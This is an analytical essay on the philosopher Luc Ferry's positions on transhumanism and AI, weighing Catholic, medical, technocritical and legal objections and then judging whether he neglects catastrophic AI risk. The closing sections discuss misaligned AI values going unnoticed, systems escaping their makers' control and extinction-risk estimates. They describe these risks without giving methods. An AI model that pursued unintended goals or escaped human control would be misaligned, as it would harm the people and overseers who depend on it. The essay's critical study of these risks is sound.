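Ferry and Rey both regard immortality and mind uploading as fantasies. Ferry dismisses them as marginal, but Rey thinks they help persuade doubtful populations to accept ever closer monitoring. His example is Verily, Google's health subsidiary, which announced in 2017 that it would sequence the genomes of 10,000 people and follow them for at least four years, partly through a watch with sensors. The project shows why a technology company wants medical data. Rey's suspicion is plausible but unproven, since the project does not show that anyone joined because of promises of eternal life.

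Rey thinks we should keep technology but also know how to do without it, because it may fail us. He apologises for so flat a conclusion.

### Catholic and medical objections

Enguerrand de Lorgeril (2020) names Ferry in *L'homme du futur*, a Catholic essay. De Lorgeril begins with a 2017 radio debate between Alexandre and Rey, in which Alexandre asked whether there was a middle way between the megalomania of the big technology companies and religions that teach us to accept death. He says Alexandre considers transhumanism inevitable but claims a critical distance from it, and then turns to Ferry. The juxtaposition is telling because an author can make almost any position look like the middle by choosing the extremes on either side.

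Like Alexandre, Ferry tends to present religious critics as preaching resignation. In 2023 he said that the ultra-conservative religious right joins the anti-capitalist left in shouting about eugenics, with help from dogmatic theologians who oppose any modernisation. He replies that nature is neither sacred nor a source of morality. He argues that predators eat the antelope with the broken leg first, whereas pensions, free medical care and the protection of disabled people all go against nature.

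That is a sound reply to anyone who thinks enhancement is wrong because it is unnatural, but official Catholic teaching also opposes it on other grounds. The Vatican's instruction *Dignitas personae* (2008) accepts, in principle, gene therapy on a patient's own body cells, but rejects changes that children would inherit, partly because of the danger to those children. It also objects that enhancement would stigmatise people who lack the favoured qualities. Ferry expressed a similar worry about inequality in 2016, so he can hardly dismiss this objection as superstition.

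Jean-François Mattei, a doctor who served as health minister in the same government as Ferry, bases his objection on his experience as president of the Red Cross. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les machines doivent servir les médecins, non les asservir* reports that he learned there that vulnerability and fragility create social bonds. He adds that the end of death would condemn us to eternal boredom. He wants people to invent a better life for themselves, with machines that serve doctors, rather than resign themselves to their condition.

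Ferry's texts offer an answer to both points. He does not expect death to end, and he thinks that people who love life would find ways to fill a longer one. As for social bonds, people with longer lives would still begin as infants and need care at the end. Illness also leads people to care for one another, but nobody would preserve an illness for that reason.

### What the law already forbids

Ferry wrote in 2016 that progress in these technologies escapes almost all coercive regulation. This is wrong for heritable gene editing in France. Since 1994, article 16-4 of the French Civil Code has forbidden altering genetic characteristics to modify a person's descendants, except for research into preventing and treating disease. Article 13 of the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention, which France ratified in 2011, similarly allows interventions on the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic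 or therapeutic purposes, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants.

Neither rule depends on the difference between curing and enhancing. Doctors may not alter the genes of an embryo that is to become a child, whether to repair a defect or to make the child cleverer. Ferry would allow the repair, so his policy would require relaxing the ban, and he does not explain how a legislator could do so without opening the way to the enhancements he fears. The French ban has lasted, although Ferry predicted that a total ban would not hold. But it has faced little pressure, because for much of that time nobody could edit an embryo's genes precisely.

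### Whether anyone can steer it

Technocritics hold that technologies are not neutral tools and that people should contest their development itself. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a collective that has investigated technology since 2001, attacks Ferry by name in its May 2016 article *Transhumanisme et cannibalisme*. The collective ridicules the argument that enhancement only continues what people have always done. By that reasoning, it says, farmers have been making genetically modified organisms since the Neolithic, and the car is merely the successor of the ox cart, even though cars transformed landscapes, polluted the air and led to wars over oil. It also points out that the same people promise continuity to critics and "disruption" to investors.

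Ferry does something similar when he calls transhumanism a revolution but points to cosmetic surgery and genetically modified maize once people become alarmed. The collective is right that a precedent for one step does not show that the next is safe. The car is also a good test of what regulation can do. Governments have made cars safer and cleaner but have left most of the roads, suburbs and dependence on oil in place.

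The collective rejects any compromise. It mocks the idea of "regulating" transhumanism, as states do with nuclear power or drug trafficking. Against Ferry, Alexandre and Besnier, it argues that a fraternal transhumanism is as impossible as an anti-racist Nazism. It denies that this comparison illustrates Godwin's law, which holds that the longer an online argument lasts, the more likely a comparison with Hitler becomes. Ferry opens his 2023 article by invoking the same law against critics of transhumanism.

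Ferry is right on this point. When a listener suggested the Nazi comparison to Besnier in 2023, Besnier answered that the Nazis' eugenics was a state programme, whereas transhumanists are mostly libertarians who consider the state obsolete. The collective's remedy, to sack Kurzweil and close Google, would also require a more powerful government than any of Ferry's proposals would.

In *« Sans limites »*, the sociologist Nicolas Le Dévédec (2021) makes a more careful argument, against transhumanists such as More, Bostrom and Roux rather than Ferry. He also rejects bioconservatism, because he thinks appeals to human nature take the politics out of the debate. Ferry's reply that nature is not sacred therefore does not answer Le Dévédec's argument.

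Following the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, Le Dévédec distinguishes two modern ideals: autonomy, in which people make their own laws, and mastery, in which they use technology to free themselves from nature. Unlike Besnier, he accepts that transhumanists are heirs of the Enlightenment, but only of its ideal of mastery. In his view, natural limits remain, and technology makes us depend on large technical systems and private companies over which we have little political control.

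Ferry uses the word "autonomy" for nearly the opposite idea. He says transhumanism replaces heteronomy, or rule from outside, with autonomy, because people choose what nature used to impose. But a man who receives a manufactured heart stops depending on the one he was born with and starts depending on whoever maintains the new one. His freedom then depends partly on his power over the manufacturer. Ferry half admits the problem when he says the giant technology companies have become richer and more powerful than most states.

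Le Dévédec argues on ecological grounds that the same refusal of limits drives both enhancement and the destruction of the living world. He shows that the two share an ideal, but not that one causes the other, and his claim that capitalism also produced the coronavirus pandemic needs more evidence than he gives. He does, however, expose a gap in Ferry's case. In his 2016 introduction, Ferry mentions the "evident" demographic problems of much longer lives but sets them aside. Rey adds that people who forecast enhancement assume that money, energy and raw materials will remain available.

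The philosopher Éric Sadin extends the worry about dependence to AI that produces text and images. In an interview with Libération (2025) about his book *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, he calls 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT was launched, a decisive date in human history because machines began to think and create for us. He argues that these systems choose probable words and so mostly reproduce what already exists, whereas people make associations that nobody can predict. This is his weaker point, since a system can form new ideas out of likely words.

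Sadin also says that large numbers of pupils have given up writing, which helps to form thought. That worry would be greater if the machines were inventive. The worry matters for Ferry because his case for longer lives depends on people continuing to learn for themselves. However, Sadin does not think the situation is hopeless. *Libération* says he describes the means we still have to regulate these technologies.

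Regulation is a good answer to Rey's problem of competition, at least if enough countries agree. Pièces et main d'œuvre would call it surrender, but the collective would have to show that governments too weak to regulate these companies could shut them down. Le Dévédec is harder to answer, because he thinks dependence on technology weakens the political power that regulation requires. Ferry prescribes regulation even though he admits that these technologies are unusually hard to regulate.

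The charge of techno-optimism is strongest on regulation, where it concerns Ferry's confidence in governments more than his confidence in technology. Legislatures have limited heritable gene editing, but they did so before the technique had an industry and millions of customers. The French authorities banned UberPop after the service had arrived, and Ferry thought the ban useless. By his own example, rules on enhancement would have to come before the treatments are on sale.

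## Ferry on artificial intelligence and the charge that he neglects catastrophe

Late regulation is most dangerous where a mistake cannot be undone, and some researchers fear that AI is such a case. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI, through misuse or its own actions, causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. No critic appears to have accused Ferry by name of neglecting this risk. The charge is an inference from what he has said and left out about AI.

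### The 2025 book

In January 2025 Ferry published *IA : grand remplacement ou complémentarité ?* (Ferry, 2025). The title applies "great replacement", a far-right slogan about immigration, to machines. The publisher's summary goes from Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to the summary, most researchers in the field are convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to surpass humans in every domain, will exist within a decade.

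The summary then lists seven questions. Why does AI perform so unexpectedly well? Will there be companies without employees? Can AI be creative in art and literature? Can machines be conscious? Are we heading for immortality? How should we regulate AI? And how can we ward off fear by organising ways for people and AI to complement each other?

The claim about researchers was too strong when the book appeared. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Many forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier, so the premise has held up better than more cautious statements of the time. If it is right, more than jobs would be at stake, because such a system would surpass us in every domain.

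The summary mentions Frankenstein, whose creature escapes him, but only as a myth that some people bring up out of fear and scepticism. Publishers write summaries to sell books, so this one is poor evidence of how Ferry weighs the danger over 326 pages. It does make clear that complementarity between people and machines is something people would have to organise, rather than something it expects to happen by itself.

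### What Ferry said in Goiânia

Ferry gave his own views on 20 November 2025, in the opening lecture of a summit on AI ethics in Goiânia, Brazil. According to O Popular's *IA é guiada por valores humanos, diz Luc Ferry* (2025), he saw AI eliminating jobs in translation, medical diagnosis, legal work and journalism, and even in literature and the visual arts. He also said that robots do not go on strike. He rejected the usual reassurance that new occupations will make up for the lost ones, arguing that those such as programming and cybersecurity require advanced training and will provide too few jobs to offset the losses.

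He thought people would stay irreplaceable in caring for and teaching children, in some manual skills and in creative work, though he also listed creative work among the kinds AI would displace. O Popular's *IA não será capaz de superar os humanos no âmbito dos valores* quotes his advice to steer children towards occupations that depend most on human relationships.

Ferry was not complacent about AI's effect on jobs, but he was far more confident about human control of AI. He said that AI, however powerful, will be programmed and so will depend on human values. In his view, even a superintelligent AI could not surpass people in moral, aesthetic, political or spiritual values, because it has opinions about them only when humans have "aligned" it with an outlook it did not choose. He also said that a machine may imitate emotion perfectly but cannot feel it.

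Alignment is the technical term for getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Ferry speaks of it as something humans have already done, whereas people who worry about catastrophe fear that it will fail. Developers train a language model on examples and on judgements of its answers, rather than writing a moral outlook into it line by line. The result can differ from what they wanted in ways that nobody notices until later, so an AI may have the wrong values even though it did not choose them.

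The danger does not depend on AI having feelings either. Ferry's old distinction between "strong" and "weak" AI does not help here, since a chess program needs no awareness to beat its opponent. If an operator gave a far more capable program a badly chosen goal and access to a power grid, it could cause a blackout without feeling any emotion. Ferry may well be right that no machine will ever be conscious, but that would be almost no evidence that people can keep one under control.

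In Goiânia he also returned to Rousseau, who wrote that an animal species is the same after a thousand years as it was in the first. Ferry said that animals are programmed and therefore not free, and he thinks this difference between animals and humans will keep some human work irreplaceable. But grouping AI with animals is strange, because AI has changed greatly in the ten years Ferry has studied it. Its developers have made most of those changes, though AI systems now do some of the research that produces their successors.

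### How much weight he gives to catastrophe

Ferry acknowledges several serious harms. Besides mass unemployment, he warned of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, and of crimes that exploit how hard they are to tell from the real thing. These misuses fall well short of catastrophe. He also discusses a superintelligent AI, but only to say what it could never do. O Popular does not report him saying anything about an AI that escapes control, weapons made with AI's help or a pause in AI development. One newspaper article cannot cover a whole lecture, so that omission proves little by itself.

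His proposals are better evidence because he ranked them. He put three measures among the most urgent: requiring people to identify content produced with AI, ending anonymous accounts on social networks, and making platforms jointly liable for what circulates on them. All three concern what people read and watch online. They might make fraud and propaganda harder, but they would hardly hinder someone who used a model to design a pathogen and would do nothing to keep an autonomous system under control. His 2016 call for international rules could be extended to cover such dangers, but he would have to say what the rules should forbid.

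Ferry also described the advance of generative AI as a path with no way back. This is a reply to people who want to give the technology up, but not to those who want to slow it down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Many thought this unwise or unenforceable, but a pause is compatible with there being no way back.

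His remark about aspirin suggests why he may underrate the problem. Its reasoning holds for medicines because a health agency that approves a bad one can withdraw it after a limited number of patients have been harmed. Nobody could withdraw an AI that had permanently escaped its makers' control, so someone can consistently accept a fair amount of risk with new drugs and much less with AI.

The charge therefore holds for the lecture as reported, in which Ferry gave catastrophe little or no weight and proposed nothing to make it less likely. The charge would need more evidence to hold for a long book that devotes one of its seven questions to regulation.

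### French voices on superintelligence

Laurent Alexandre proposes a much bolder programme of human enhancement than Ferry does, but he is more worried about machines. In the November 2026 interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, he expects AI to exceed the intelligence of nearly all humans in 2027 and superintelligence to arrive during the next French president's term. He points to mathematicians who had said that AI would never solve high-level problems and now find that it can outdo them. He is right about this. In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, although they said that the real goal is understanding.

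Alexandre says that AI could, rationally speaking, govern better than politicians, but that handing it power would be extremely dangerous. He calls it an intelligent species that could become far superior to humanity. He thinks AI should not improve itself without supervision or take decisions without human permission.

Both men want people to stay in charge, but Ferry says that AI *cannot* replace us in ethics and politics, while Alexandre says that we *must not* let it. The difference matters because legislators who believe replacement is impossible have no reason to prepare for it, even if Ferry is wrong. Alexandre's limits at least address loss of control, though he does not explain who would inspect the laboratories or what would count as permission when a system makes thousands of small decisions an hour.

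They nevertheless work together. *« La nullité des politiques »* (2026), a user's post on AgoraVox, presents a joint masterclass on AI by the two men as an appeal to lawmakers. According to the poster, its message is that the world is moving and it is time to move with it, which sounds more like a call to adapt than one for restraint. One reader commented that politicians who had also heard Luc Julia, a French engineer known for his scepticism about AI, would no longer know whom to believe.

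By then the general press was discussing extinction. In September, Atlantico's *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026) brought together Alexandre and four other commentators to discuss a 10 per cent risk that AI will wipe out humanity, after warnings from researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere. The figure is a judgement, since there are no past human extinctions to count, but it is not confined to one company. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Even a government that put the risk at 1 per cent could rank it above anonymous accounts.

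Other French writers doubt that there is anything to rank. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, calls talk of superintelligence marketing. An essay in the online review La Vie des idées (2025) draws on Gilbert Simondon, a twentieth-century French philosopher of technology, and treats the singularity and the fears in the March 2023 letter as mythology. The essay objects to metaphors that attribute personal capacities such as intelligence, learning and agency to machines. It argues that these seemingly innocent metaphors run all through transhumanism, which it considers the main ideology of Silicon Valley and useful to the companies there. Its main example is Kurzweil, whom it wrongly calls the movement's founder.

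The essay is a good warning against assuming that a machine has wishes. Ferry, who denies that machines feel anything, could agree with that much. But a company can profit from a fear that is justified, and one can describe the danger without any of these metaphors, as a system that does things its operators did not intend and that they cannot stop. Researchers can investigate whether that happens by testing systems, whereas studying the history of an idea will not settle the question.

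A writer can be much more hostile to Silicon Valley than Ferry is and still worry less about catastrophe. Some technocritics regard superintelligence as a story the industry tells about itself, and they think that taking the threat seriously helps advertise the product. Ferry gives the possibility more credit than they do, since he at least reasons about what a superintelligent AI could do.

Hostility to the vocabulary does not have to lead there, however. In *Intelligence artificielle*, an op-ed for the newspaper *La Croix*, Besnier, Besse and Duquesne (a philosopher, a mathematician and a journalist) also complain about the word "intelligence", which they say has biased discussion since the 1950s. In their view, algorithms simulate and surpass only a few cognitive functions. Yet they are alarmed that the success of ChatGPT has set off massive investment without anyone asking about the risks.

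The philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi (2026) discuss very powerful AI and autonomous robots in *IA, quo vadis ?*, a chapter of a collective book on emerging technologies. They write that AI came suddenly to public attention but is the outcome of a long theoretical and technical development. Ferry's publisher, by contrast, describes exponential progress that nobody had foreseen. Andler and Khamassi's account reflects worse on governments, because it implies that they had decades to prepare.

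### Complementarity at work

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI can do alone. "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (OpenAI, November 2026) looked at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, needed no help to complete 46 per cent of the tasks they were given in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Google DeepMind's figures give more support to the idea that humans and AI are complementary. "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

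OpenAI's percentage covers tasks that people had chosen to hand over, while DeepMind's covers changes to code, and neither measures jobs. If one programmer directs work that used to occupy five, a human has contributed to every change, but four people are still out of work. AI can therefore complement people in each task and still replace workers across a profession, which is roughly what Ferry predicted in Goiânia. His example has held up less well, because he named programming among the new occupations, and it is the field where AI has advanced furthest.

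OpenAI's share doubled in seven months, so today's complementarity may be temporary. The share may also level off as the easier tasks run out. Software is an unusual field because a programmer can often check quickly whether the code works, so we can infer little from these figures about teachers or nurses, whose work Ferry thinks will last. We can infer nothing from them about catastrophe, because an AI could be dangerous or otherwise harmless whether it works well alongside people or takes all their jobs.

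### The European rules

Ferry's other main claim is that states can regulate AI. The European Union has gone further than most with its AI Act of 2024. But according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. If Alexandre is right about 2027, AI will have overtaken nearly everyone before those duties begin.

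The delay is less damaging to Ferry than it looks, because it does not show that Europe has given up on preventing catastrophe. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which in the Act mostly means those used in areas such as hiring, credit, schooling and medical devices, where a faulty system can wrong one person at a time. A separate part of the Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and those duties began in August 2025.

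Europe has acted faster on the harms Ferry talks about most. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and apps that make fake nude images of people. The Act itself requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, which is close to the first of Ferry's three measures. Legislators find it easier to ban a product that almost everyone despises than to restrict one that companies and voters want.

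The high-risk duties may still work once they apply, and the delay may even help if regulators use it to write clearer standards. The duties on powerful models are already in force, but nobody knows how well they would work on a system that its makers could not control.
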